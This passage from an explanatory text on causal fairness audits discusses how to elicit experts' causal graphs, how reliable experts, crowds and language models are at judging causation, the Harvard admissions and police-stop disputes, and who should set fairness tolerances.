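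| Where the confounder appeared | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both graphs | 7 | Age, income |
| Researchers' graph only | 6 | Gender, waiting time |
| Experts' graph only | 2 | English language level, digital literacy |

The group had only two half-hour sessions, so its members may have forgotten gender rather than rejected it. The researchers kept all 15 confounders, which seems sensible, but an auditor who relied on the workshop alone would have left gender out.

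Experts given more time may still not finish a causal graph. *Consensus elements for observational research on COVID-19-related long-term outcomes* describes a two-day remote meeting at which none of four groups finished one. Four investigators completed a graph over four further meetings, then revised it until the wider group agreed, so the agreement is weak evidence that the groups would have reached the same graph separately.

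Experts agree more easily about things they can see. For *Urinary tract infections in children*, specialists from several hospital departments found many of the arrows in the causal diagram uncontroversial, because they connected events that were often visible and happened in a clear order. A core team had drawn the first version of the diagram, which may also have helped. Experts may find it harder to agree about unrecorded tutoring at a law school, because the auditor can't see it and its timing is unclear.

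Disagreement about which variables to include can reverse a study's conclusion. *Let's DAG in* cites a project in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets. Some found effects in opposite directions, partly because their models included different variables.

### Four qualities of an expert

Lin and colleagues distinguish four qualities that can vary independently. They call the second one "belief validity", but it means accuracy.

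| Quality | What it means | A law-school expert who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How much of the graph the expert knows about | A teacher who understands grades but not test preparation |
| Accuracy | How well the expert's beliefs match the truth | A researcher who has an arrow backwards |
| Confidence | How sure the expert claims to be | A sociologist who is usually right but always hesitates |
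| Trustworthiness | Whether the expert answers carefully and in good faith | A consultant who says what the school wants to hear |

In a hypothetical example, a lung specialist knows a great deal about smoking but nothing about how travel affects tuberculosis, and so leaves that arrow in the causal diagram unspecified. A second practitioner answers every question and gets some wrong. The auditor should trust the specialist's answers but be cautious about all of the practitioner's.

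This works only if the auditor can distinguish "there is no effect" from "I don't know". Lin and colleagues' survey used zero for no perceived effect and had no separate answer for "I don't know". If a teacher entered zero for the arrow from group membership to test scores because they knew nothing about the test, an auditor might delete the forbidden path and pass the school.

### How the question changes the answer

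Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, compare three ways of asking people what they believe about causes:

- **Numbers.** The researcher asks how likely each outcome would be if somebody set a variable to a particular value. This makes few assumptions about how people think, but the number of questions grows quickly. Asking about every possible effect can also suggest effects that the person had never considered.
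- **Words.** People explain the causes in their own sentences. This is the most natural method, but somebody has to translate the sentences into a model.
- **Pictures.** People draw a graph. This is quick, but they may not realise that a missing arrow is the stronger claim. An arrow means that there may be an effect, whereas a missing arrow rules out a direct one.

In one experiment, people spent 100 rounds learning about three yes-or-no variables, then answered a full list of numerical questions and drew a graph. Their numerical answers predicted their choices well, but their graphs predicted neither the choices nor the numerical answers. This is worrying for auditors, who usually want a graph, even though the participants weren't specialists drawing a familiar system.

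A different problem with written explanations is that readers can disagree about which causal links they describe. In another study, people wrote down what they thought had caused a rise in inflation, and two research assistants turned each answer into a graph. When one assistant drew a link, the other drew it 77% of the time. They produced the same complete graph for 51% of the answers. When one assistant's graph included an indirect effect, the other's graph matched it only 21% of the time.

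Both assistants were reading the same words, so an apparent disagreement between two experts may come only from differences between their note-takers. This risk is especially high for path-specific audits, which depend on which effects are indirect. An auditor can reduce it by showing the expert the finished graph and reading out what each missing arrow implies.

### Whether experts are right

Lin and colleagues cite a network of 394 terms, built by about 100 people, as evidence that crowds can construct large causal graphs. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) recruited the workers for *Efficient Crowd Exploration of Large Networks* on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Workers first proposed causes, such as poverty and ambition. They then built chains of effects, such as poverty → hunger → starvation, and edited one another's chains. In the main stage, 96 workers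 produced most of the 1,567 chains, which together contained 1,329 different cause-and-effect pairs.

Nobody knows the true network, so a network's size doesn't show how accurate it is. Discovery caused knowledge in 57 chains, and knowledge caused discovery in 64. When Berenberg and Bagrow showed pairs from the network to new workers, most approved of the existing links. They also approved of most of the unlinked pairs that were two steps apart, which suggests that people readily mistake an indirect effect for a direct one.

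In a separate experiment with known answers, Berenberg and Bagrow took 85 established cause-and-effect pairs and shuffled the terms to make pairs that were probably unrelated. The majority of workers called 80% of the established pairs causal, but also 40% of the shuffled ones. The scoring behind the 80% was lenient, because an answer counted as causal even if it had the direction backwards. Some shuffled pairs could really be related, so the 40% may overstate the workers' errors.

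If those rates are accurate and half of all candidate arrows were real, 67% of the arrows the crowd accepted would be real. If only one in ten candidates were real, as might happen in a large graph with few arrows, the figure would be 18%. The workers were usually less confident about shuffled pairs, so their confidence was somewhat informative.

Laboratory experiments show when people judge causes more accurately. Ambuehl and colleagues report that participants in one study chose the correct three-variable graph from two options 87% of the time when they could intervene freely. In another study, participants who only watched a three-variable system for 50 trials did no better than chance at choosing the right graph from five. People also do better when they know the order of events, when there is little random noise, and when each effect has few causes. The law school's experts would know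 the order of grades and tests, but would have few of the other advantages.

One common mistake is to add a direct arrow from X to Z when the true structure is the chain X → Y → Z. If group membership affected test scores only through grades, an expert who made this mistake would tell the auditor about a forbidden direct path that didn't exist. Paying experts more may not help. In another experiment, about three-fifths of participants consistently rejected incorrect models, and tripling the stakes made no difference.

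Specialists know more than these participants, but they make causal mistakes too. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, warns that domain experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation and sometimes don't understand the system well enough. According to *How causal information affects decisions*, causal models helped people in unfamiliar situations but could make people with experience of a subject less confident and less accurate.

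Checking an expert's graph against one that an algorithm has learned from the data doesn't show which is right when the two differ, as they did in Nagesh and colleagues' heart-failure study. Agreement is also little evidence that either is right if one graph helped shape the other. *CAUSALRLSTACK*, for instance, used an expert's graph to remove implausible links from a graph learned from HIV data, then noted that the result was consistent with established knowledge.

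Experts' ratings of discovered graphs can have a similar flaw. In *Learning debiased graph representations from the OMOP common data model*, eight experts assessed automatically generated graphs of cancer records. Early participants found this hard without a standard for comparison, so the researchers added a hand-made graph labelled "gold standard". The experts then rated the automatic graphs below the hand-made one. They may have been right, but they already knew from the label which graph was supposed to be better.

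Many published graphs can't be checked even this far. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 graphs and found that 70% came with no stated basis for their arrows and only 15% with any report of expert involvement.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

An expert is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely turn out to be true about 80% of the time. Cooke's method measures this with its test questions. There are several reasons why an expert who does well on them might still be a poor judge of hidden confounding:

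- Questions with known answers are ones that somebody managed to answer, often because the events were visible or an experiment was possible. The audit needs help with the questions that are left.
- Experts get feedback on some judgements and not on others. A teacher can see how students do after tutoring, but never learns how far all the hidden causes together distort the estimated effect of grades.
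- An expert might remember the answer to a test question from a published study.
- Some assumptions have no answer that anybody could check. No test can score a judgement about how well an applicant's rank in one group matches the rank they would have had in the other.

Auditors can at least choose test questions that resemble the real one. *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* (Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of drawing causal graphs, using data from patients given a placebo in a heart-drug trial. Researchers are almost certain that taking the placebo regularly does not affect the risk of death, so a good graph should identify adjustments that bring the estimated effect close to zero. This tests the graph as a whole, although a bad graph could also pass if its errors cancelled out.

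A law-school auditor could go further by hiding a variable that the school had recorded. If the records included parents' income, for example, the auditor could leave it out, ask experts how much including it would change the estimated effect of grades on test scores, and then check their answers. This is almost exactly the kind of judgement that the audit needs. However, the test would cover only causes that somebody had thought to record, and those may be easier to judge than the rest.

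### Language models as experts

A language model costs much less to consult than a panel of experts, and fatigue doesn't limit how many questions it can answer about the arrows in a causal diagram. Zhang, Kota and colleagues (2024), in *CausalChat*, used GPT-4 in place of a crowd because such models "effectively encapsulate the viewpoints of a large crowd". When they asked what might confound the relationship between poor access to healthy food and violent crime, GPT-4 named six candidates, including residential segregation. A list like this could help an education expert who would otherwise think only of tutoring.

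Drawing a whole causal graph is harder. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models the text of 292 academic papers without their causal diagrams and asked them to reconstruct the diagrams. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.535 overall, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.85 for whether its arrows had support in the text or the published diagram, but only 0.31 for how well it recovered the published arrows. An auditor who treated arrows missing from the model's diagram as claims of no effect would therefore make many mistakes.

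The strongest of these models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But even a perfect score would only show that a model can reproduce what researchers published, because Saklad and colleagues used the papers' diagrams as the correct answers. A model would lose marks for adding a hidden cause that the researchers had overlooked, unless the paper's text supported it.

This matters when an auditor uses a model to check an expert. Both may have learned from the same papers and picked up the same mistakes. Suppose that each is wrong about 20% of arrows:

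| Arrows that both get wrong | How often they agree | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 6% |
| 10% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 20% |

The expert and the model are equally accurate in every row, but their agreement is least informative in the row where they agree most. Saklad and colleagues treat the human answer as correct, so their scores can't show which row is closest to the truth. Lin and colleagues have started a public collection of human and model judgements about the same networks, which could help. But standard networks such as Asia are widely published, so a model might reproduce the answers from its training data.

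Consulting more models has limited value for the same reason. If n advisers are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, twenty advisers give about as much information as three independent ones, and a hundred give only slightly more. This also holds for human experts. When Eulig and colleagues tested their method for rejecting bad graphs, some of their simulated experts guessed at random wherever they lacked knowledge. Random errors tend to cancel when judgements are combined, unlike errors from a shared tendency to see causes everywhere.

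Debate between language models can improve their answers. In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025), models took on roles such as an expert on the order of events and an expert on preconditions. All of them became more accurate after a debate, although the preconditions expert often changed its answers for the worse. These gains don't show that debate would correct a mistake that every model had learned.

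Lin and colleagues call language models "imperfect experts" and want their answers to complement human ones, not dominate them. They also suggest using models as a check when a crowd shares a misconception, which would work only if the models hadn't learned it too.

### When the audited firm chooses the experts

A firm can get the answer it wants from honest experts by choosing which ones to appoint. Suppose ten education experts estimate the chance that hidden confounding is strong enough to overturn the law school's favourable verdict. Their estimates of 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% average 30%. If the school talks to all ten and then appoints the three least worried, the panel's average is about 7%.

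Test questions might not reveal the problem, because those three could be as well calibrated as the others on questions with known answers. The usual advice about bias may not help either. *Comparative effectiveness research*, which concerns medical studies, recommends including recognised experts, excluding those with obvious bias and identifying disagreements between groups of experts, but the school's three experts could all be well recognised and have no obvious bias. It would be safer if someone independent drew the panel at random from a list of qualified people before anyone calculates the breaking point.

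The firm may also control what the experts learn. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a theoretical example in which a worker thinks that higher salaries lead people to get more education. In fact, IQ affects both, but the worker hasn't thought of it. Somebody who knows about the effect of IQ truthfully tells the worker that experience is related to salary but not to education. The worker then wrongly concludes that education raises salaries, because no other graph of those three variables fits the facts.

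A lender could brief its experts in the same way, mentioning facts that make a forbidden path look like a permitted one. In this theory, one or two well-chosen facts are often enough to convince somebody that a link exists, but convincing them that there is no link requires revealing every common cause. Researchers don't yet know whether people respond to new variables like this. But in an experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues cite, participants influenced others by proposing interpretations of data that both could see. Experts therefore need to be able to examine the records and ask their own questions, instead of relying on the firm's summary.

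An expert's hope of being hired again by the firm can also affect their answers. Lin and colleagues suggest treating inconsistent answers as a sign of unreliable beliefs, but an expert who slants their answers to please a client can do so consistently.

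## Disputes in which experts chose different assumptions

Two capable economists can analyse the same records and disagree about whether anybody suffered discrimination. This happened in a lawsuit about admissions to Harvard, in which each side hired its own expert. Academics who study police stops have had a similar dispute. People made all the decisions in both cases, but the statistical problem is the same as in an audit of software, because the answer depends on which variables the analyst adjusts for and which people are in the data.

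### Harvard's personal rating

Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes the use of race in admissions, accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. SFFA's expert was Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University, and Harvard's was David Card of the University of California, Berkeley.

They disagreed about a score called the personal rating. Harvard's admissions staff read each applicant's essays, letters and interview reports and rated qualities such as kindness and courage. Asian Americans received lower personal ratings than white applicants on average. The experts' choices imply different causal graphs:

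- Arcidiacono: race → personal rating → admission. The staff's ratings are partly a response to race, so adjusting for them hides part of the discrimination.
- Card: personal qualities → personal rating → admission. The rating records real differences between applicants that no other variable captures, so leaving it out makes those differences look like discrimination.

Both graphs also allow a direct arrow from race to admission, which is what each expert was trying to measure.

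After the trial, Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, estimated that typical Asian American applicants would be admitted 19% more often if Harvard treated them as white. That is an increase of about 1 percentage point, because Harvard rejects nearly all applicants. Adjusting for the personal rating reduced the estimated penalty by less than half. Card included the rating in his model and found no statistically significant penalty, so the rating can't explain the whole disagreement.

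An invented example shows why neither choice is safe. Suppose our law school starts interviewing applicants, and admits 60% of those with a high interview rating and 20% of those with a low one. If 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 get a high rating, the school admits 36% of group 0 and 44% of group 1. The gap is 8 percentage points without adjusting for the rating and zero after adjusting for it.

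| Why group 0 gets fewer high ratings | Part of the gap due to biased ratings |
|---|---|
| Fewer of its applicants have the qualities the school wants | 0 points |
| Half the difference is real and half is interviewers' bias | 4 points |
| Interviewers' bias | 8 points |

In the middle row, both analyses are wrong. Leaving out a legitimate factor creates the appearance of bias, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias, while including a tainted factor hides real bias. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, follow the legal scholar Ian Ayres in calling the second error included-variable bias, and think it gets far too little attention.

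In the 2020 version of their paper, Arcidiacono and colleagues argued that omitted variables were unlikely to overturn their result. Asian American applicants were considerably stronger than white applicants on the recorded characteristics that help admission, and the model predicted Harvard's decisions extremely well. If the unrecorded qualities followed the same pattern, adjusting for them would make the estimated penalty larger. This argument is reasonable for unrecorded academic strengths but weaker for personal qualities, because the dispute was about whether those follow the same pattern.

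The researchers were not neutral. Arcidiacono and colleagues disclose that Arcidiacono was SFFA's expert witness and that Kinsler was its consultant, although SFFA did not fund the paper. Harvard had chosen Card as its own expert witness.

### Which applicants to include

Harvard gives an advantage in admissions to recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of staff and people on a list kept by the dean. In *Legacy and Athlete Preferences at Harvard*, Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2019) found that over 43% of the white students Harvard admitted were in these categories, compared with under 16% of admitted students who were African American, Asian American or Hispanic.

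Arcidiacono left recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of faculty and staff, and applicants on the dean's interest list out of his main analysis of Harvard admissions. Card included them because they compete with everybody else for the same places. According to an objection filed in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Card's models contained many applicants whom racial penalties did not affect, including people with no realistic chance of admission.

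The average penalty that an analyst finds against Asian American applicants depends on how many applicants with little chance of admission are included. Why Evolution Is True's *Harvard tries to reduce the number of Asian American students* (2018) quotes an illustration of Arcidiacono's results, in which an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 32% chance had he been white. The same change in the odds would raise a 1% chance only to about 1.4%. Adding thousands of applicants with chances that low therefore reduces the average penalty, even though Harvard treats the strong applicants exactly as before.

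Both experts could draw the same causal graph, with one arrow from race to admission and another from the special categories to admission. They disagreed about whether race had an equally strong effect on all applicants, which a causal graph does not show. Adding an interaction term to the model lets the effect of race vary between kinds of applicant, and the filing criticises Card for leaving such terms out.

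### What the courts decided

Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She agreed with Card about keeping the special categories in the analysis, but considered models both with and without the personal rating. She accepted that nobody had fully explained the gap in ratings, though letters from teachers and counsellors might have accounted for some of it. She was not persuaded that Harvard had intended to discriminate against Asian Americans. An appeals court upheld her decision in 2020. It reviewed her factual findings for clear error, so it did not have to decide which expert had the better model.

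In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that the way Harvard openly considered race when choosing students was unlawful. The Court did not have to decide whether staff had marked Asian Americans down on the personal rating, and the dispute between Arcidiacono and Card remained unsettled.

### How biased stops can hide biased force

Researchers who study police violence often compare how frequently officers use force against people of different races whom they stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this comparison is misleading if race affects whom the police stop, which is the selection problem described earlier.

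Suppose officers see white and minority people in the same situations, with 100 serious incidents and 200 minor ones for each group. They stop everyone involved in the serious incidents, but only minority people in the minor ones.

| | White people | Minority people |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 40 | 50 |
| Stops for minor incidents | 0 | 200 |
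| Uses of force in those stops | 0 | 20 |
| Force as a share of all stops | 40% | 23% |

Officers used force more readily against minority people in serious incidents, but a researcher with only the totals would conclude that officers were much gentler with them. We also assume that if officers had stopped white people in minor incidents, they would have used force against 5% of them, compared with 10% of minority people.

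How much of the force was discriminatory depends on whether we take the stops as given. If the 300 minority people had been white and officers had stopped them anyway, there would have been 50 uses of force instead of 70, so race accounts for 20. If they had been white and officers had applied their usual standard for stopping white people, there would have been 40, so race accounts for 30. In the terms used earlier for path-specific fairness, the difference is whether the path race → stop → force counts as unfair.

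Knox and colleagues mainly study the second quantity. For minority people whom police stopped, their correction is

true effect = observed gap + ρ × (rate of force against stopped white people)

where ρ is the share of minority stops that would not have happened had the person been white. In the example, ρ is two-thirds, so the effect is −16.7 + ⅔ × 40 = 10 percentage points, or 30 of the 300 stops.

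The records do not show ρ, the share of stops that were discriminatory. Knox and colleagues calculated a value of 32% for Black people from an earlier study of New York stops that adjusted for past arrests. They checked it against another study, in which officers found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of stops of white people and 2.5% of stops of Black people. If non-discriminatory stops turn up such evidence equally often for both groups, at least 1 − 2.5/3.8, or 34%, of the stops of Black people were discriminatory.

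They then reanalysed about five million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had also studied. With the usual method, they estimated that about 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people would not have happened had those people been white. With the correction, the estimate was 39%.

This result needs several assumptions besides the value of ρ. Officers must report all force. They must never stop a white person they would have ignored if that person had belonged to a minority. Discriminatory stops must be no more likely to lead to force than other stops. And officers must encounter white and minority people in comparable circumstances, once the analysis adjusts for the recorded details. Knox and colleagues say that other studies also need this last assumption. They do not defend it as true, but want to show that serious problems would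 remain even if it held.

### The reply about two decision-makers

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that biased stops or arrests need not invalidate every later comparison. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the files of people police have arrested and decides whether to charge them. The prosecutor learns a person's race only after the arrest. A researcher studying how the prosecutor responds to race can therefore take the arrest as given, even if the officer who made it was biased.

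They call the assumption they need subset ignorability:

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1

M = 1 means police arrested the person, Z is the person's race as the prosecutor perceives it, and X is everything recorded about the case. Y(z) is the decision the prosecutor would make if they perceived the person's race as z. The assumption is that Z is unrelated to Y(z) among arrested people with the same recorded details. It holds if the researcher has data on everything that influenced the prosecutor. The researcher also needs Black and white people with similar files to compare.

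Gaebler and colleagues tested estimates of a prosecutor's bias on simulated cases in which officers discriminated both in making arrests and in writing reports. The estimates were accurate when the researcher had the officers' reports. Without the reports, the estimates were too low, and their 95% intervals contained the true value in only 1% to 30% of the datasets.

Gaebler and colleagues then analysed real charging decisions, in the study that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticised. It covered 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, where prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment, Black people were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be charged, with a 95% interval from 1.8 points less likely to 0.2 points more likely. A hidden factor as influential as criminal history would not have changed the sign of the estimate. One as influential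 as all the recorded factors combined, except the alleged offence, could have moved the estimate above 13 points. Gaebler and colleagues considered that an extreme case and concluded that perceived race had a limited effect.

### Whether the biases would have to cancel

An early draft by Gaebler and colleagues said their formal results held whether there were two decision-makers or one. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, criticising the use of subset ignorability for police force, where the same officer decides whether to stop somebody and whether to use force.

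Knox and colleagues prove that even if researchers could randomly assign people of different races to encounters with police, the assumption would hold only if the incidents behind minority stops and those behind white stops happened to carry the same average risk of force. If police never discriminate against white people, this would require officers to be as violent towards jaywalkers as towards people committing assault. In our example, officers use force against minority people in 50% of serious stops and 10% of minor ones, so the assumption fails badly. If the encounters already differ between groups, the bias from that difference has to cancel the bias from selection exactly. Knox and colleagues call these "knife-edge" conditions.

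Few observational studies would pass a test of exact equality, though, and Gaebler and colleagues claim only that subset ignorability may hold approximately. The size of the error matters more than whether it is exactly zero. For police use of force, there is good reason to expect a large error, because an officer's suspicion can lead to both the stop and the force, and the records rarely capture that suspicion. *Is this estimand really an average treatment effect?* (2020), a statistician's blog post about the dispute, calls hidden common causes of this kind "quite likely".

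The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Knox and colleagues accept that subset ignorability holds automatically if nothing hidden affects both decisions. That condition is more plausible for a prosecutor who sees only a file than for an officer on the street. In the later version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination by a single decision-maker is hard to measure, particularly in police use of force.

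*Bias both ways* challenges a different part of the argument, the claim that the usual method always understates discrimination. It imagines two equally common types of officer:

| | Diligent officers | Lazy, violent officers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping a white person | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of stopping a minority person | 60% | 20% |
| Force against stopped white people | 10% | 10% |
| Force against stopped minority people | 20% | 90% |

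The violent officers are twice as likely to stop a minority person as a white person, so minority people are more likely to have met one. The true effect is 25 points if we take the stops as given and 26 if we count the effect of race on stops. The observed gap in force is about 28 points, so the usual method now slightly overstates discrimination. This does not contradict Knox and colleagues' proof, because they assumed that discriminatory stops were no more likely than others to lead to force. An expert on policing might have useful evidence about that assumption, but few would have an opinion about subset ignorability.

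### Adjusting for risk instead of everything

Jung and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing which variables are tainted. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Use everything recorded, including race, to predict the outcome that the decision-maker cares about.
2. Compare decisions for people in different groups with the same predicted risk, adjusting for nothing else.
3. Check how far hidden factors could change the result.

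A tainted variable can then justify a gap only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. Suppose our law school cares only about whether students pass their first year, and interview ratings do not predict this. If the two groups are equally likely to pass, the method compares them directly and finds the full gap of 8 points. If the ratings predict passing equally well for both groups, they may explain the gap. If interviewers mark down good applicants from group 0, students from that group will do better than others with the same rating, which the first step can detect because it uses group membership.

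Jung and colleagues relate their method to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for certain jobs. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with doing the job well. Adjusting for diplomas would have reduced the racial gap in the company's decisions, but the workers were challenging the diploma rule itself.

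One study examined 2.2 million stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they suspect that person of carrying a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups. Adjusting for everything recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to about 1.2, but adjusting only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon gave a substantially larger disparity. White people were the most likely to be carrying a weapon, at an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people.

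In a simulation based on the same records, officers ignored race but relied on factors that predicted risk poorly. The true risk-adjusted odds were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these figures almost exactly, whereas ordinary regression, which adjusted for everything, suggested almost no disparity. Ordinary regression correctly showed that the simulated officers did not respond to race itself, but it failed to detect that their methods burdened minority people for no good reason.

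The method's assumptions limit where it can help:

- The decision must have a clear goal that somebody can measure. Finding weapons qualifies. Harvard wanted many things from its students, and no single outcome captures them.
- Risk must be the only legitimate consideration. If finding a weapon near a school matters more, the researcher can adjust for location, but that may bring back included-variable bias.
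- The recorded outcome must be accurate. If the law school's teachers graded one group unfairly, the predictions would inherit the problem.
- Officers learn whether somebody has a weapon only if they frisk them, so people with the same recorded details must be equally risky whether or not officers frisked them. This fails if officers respond to suspicious answers that they don't write down.

Jung and colleagues address the last problem with a sensitivity analysis, and report that their findings appear robust to substantial hidden confounding. They originally described a hidden factor using three numbers: how common it is, how strongly it affects the decision and how strongly it affects the outcome. The newer *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* uses a single number, the average gap between true and estimated risk, which a police expert would probably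 find easier to judge.

The method also takes the stops as given. If officers stopped Black people on weaker grounds, comparing frisks among everyone they stopped would not measure that injustice.

### What more evidence could have settled

Some of these disagreements were about facts that nobody had recorded. To find out whether Harvard's staff marked Asian Americans down, researchers could have asked trained readers to re-rate the same files with names and mentions of race removed. Gaebler and colleagues cite a field trial that did something similar with prosecutors' files. The test would be imperfect because essays can still reveal an applicant's background, and it would miss any bias in the teachers' letters, which the readers would also see.

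In police stops, the missing data are about the people whom officers saw but did not stop. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras to photograph a random sample of passing cars, then matching number plates to records of stops. Researchers would then know how many drivers of each race had passed and most of what an officer could have seen. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) uses the ratio of the groups' risks of force to show how much this information could change the result. In our example, force is 0.58 times as common in minority stops as in white stops. But officers stopped minority people three times as often in the same situations, so their overall risk of force was 0.58 × 3, or about 1.75, times as high. The cameras still would not record an officer's mood, so researchers could not reliably separate bias in the stop from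 bias in what followed.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. If Harvard's staff rated every recommendation letter fairly but some teachers wrote biased ones, somebody would still have to decide whether Harvard was responsible for the result. Separate estimates for athletes, alumni's children and ordinary applicants would show how Harvard treated each group, but not whether a preference that mostly helps white applicants is acceptable. If an officer stops somebody because of race and then uses the same force as in any other stop, whether the force also counts as discrimination depends on how we define discrimination.

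In data from Gaebler and colleagues, prosecutors considered 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession and charged Black and white people at nearly identical rates. Yet 62% of the people they charged were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues say that if prosecuting these crimes does not serve the community's goals, the burden on Black residents is unjustified and discriminatory, even if every prosecutor treated similar files alike.

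## Who decides what counts as unacceptable unfairness

After the experts have given their estimates, the law school still has three decisions to make:

1. **Which pathways to permit.** The school has permitted the path from group membership through grades and forbidden the direct path to the test score.
2. **How much forbidden influence to tolerate.** So far, the limit has been a CFU of 0.04.
3. **How much doubt to accept before acting.** The school could drop a score that is probably unfair, or one that has even a small chance of being unfair.

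### How the tolerance changes the expert's question

In the earlier sensitivity analysis, a correlation of p between the errors for grades and test scores gave the school's path-specific score, G + 2e_L, an unfairness of

CFU = p² / (1 − p²)

so for a tolerance t, the breaking point is

p = √(t / (1 + t))

Raising the tolerance from 0.04 to 0.25 moves the breaking point from about 0.20 to about 0.45. A hidden cause that affected grades and test scores equally would then have to account for about 45% of the unexplained variation in both, instead of about 20%.

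Suppose an expert thinks p is at most 0.3, so CFU could reach 0.10. Given that same opinion about tutoring, the school can't rule out unacceptable unfairness if the tolerance is 0.04, but it passes if the tolerance is 0.25.

Few people have a view on the right limit for an average squared change in scores, so it helps to convert the limit into applicants. In this example, changing A along the forbidden path moves everybody's score by the square root of CFU. If the school admits half of the disadvantaged group, we can calculate how many of its rejected applicants would otherwise have got in:

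| CFU | Change in each score | Places lost per 1,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 36 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 56 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 88 |

An admissions board could have a sensible argument about whether 36 or 88 is too many.

The third decision matters when experts give probabilities instead of firm limits. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that p is above 0.20 and a 5% chance that it is above 0.45. The school can make two mistakes, dropping a fair score or keeping an unfair one. To minimise the expected cost, it should drop the score if the chance of excessive unfairness is greater than

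cost of dropping a fair score / (cost of dropping a fair score + cost of keeping an unfair one)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 50%. If keeping an unfair score is four times as bad, it is 20%.

| Tolerance | Chance of exceeding it | Both mistakes equally bad | Keeping an unfair score four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 30% | Keep | Drop |
| 0.25 | 5% | Keep | Keep |

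The school should decide which pathways to forbid before it consults an expert about tutoring. If it also forbade the path through grades, A would change everyone's score by 0.5 points through grades alone. CFU would then be 0.25 at every value of p, so the score would fail a tolerance of 0.04 whatever the expert thought.

### Whether experts can avoid value judgements

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We would want much stronger evidence that the drug was safe than that the buckles were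 sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. This is useful for audits because a law school and a scholarship fund could use the same estimate of hidden confounding even if their mistakes had different consequences.

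Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted that 30% is the right number, and might have kept checking if more had been at stake. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that scientists face inductive risk earlier in their work too. In one of her examples, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, and not counting them makes it more likely that a real danger is missed.

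Auditors make similar choices when they decide which causal graphs to exclude and which recorded variable to use as a benchmark for hidden variables. Rho and colleagues left out the most extreme 5% of their sampled results, which makes an audit less likely to detect serious unfairness.

Jeffrey's reply seems right about the final verdict but not about all these smaller choices. An auditor can reduce the influence of a choice by repeating the calculation with a different one and reporting both results. The wording of the question also matters. Kilbertus and colleagues would ask experts whether a level of confounding is "plausible", but one expert might call a 10% chance plausible while another might require 40%. Each would then be making part of the third decision without saying so. If experts are asked for a probability instead, they leave that decision to somebody else.

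### Who could make the decisions

Firms often make all three decisions by default. They know what their software is for and can change it quickly, but they benefit from a generous tolerance. They may also have made a more important choice before the audit starts, which is what the software predicts. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs, not how ill they were. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have increased the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who accepted cost as the right target could have found that the software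 predicted it well.

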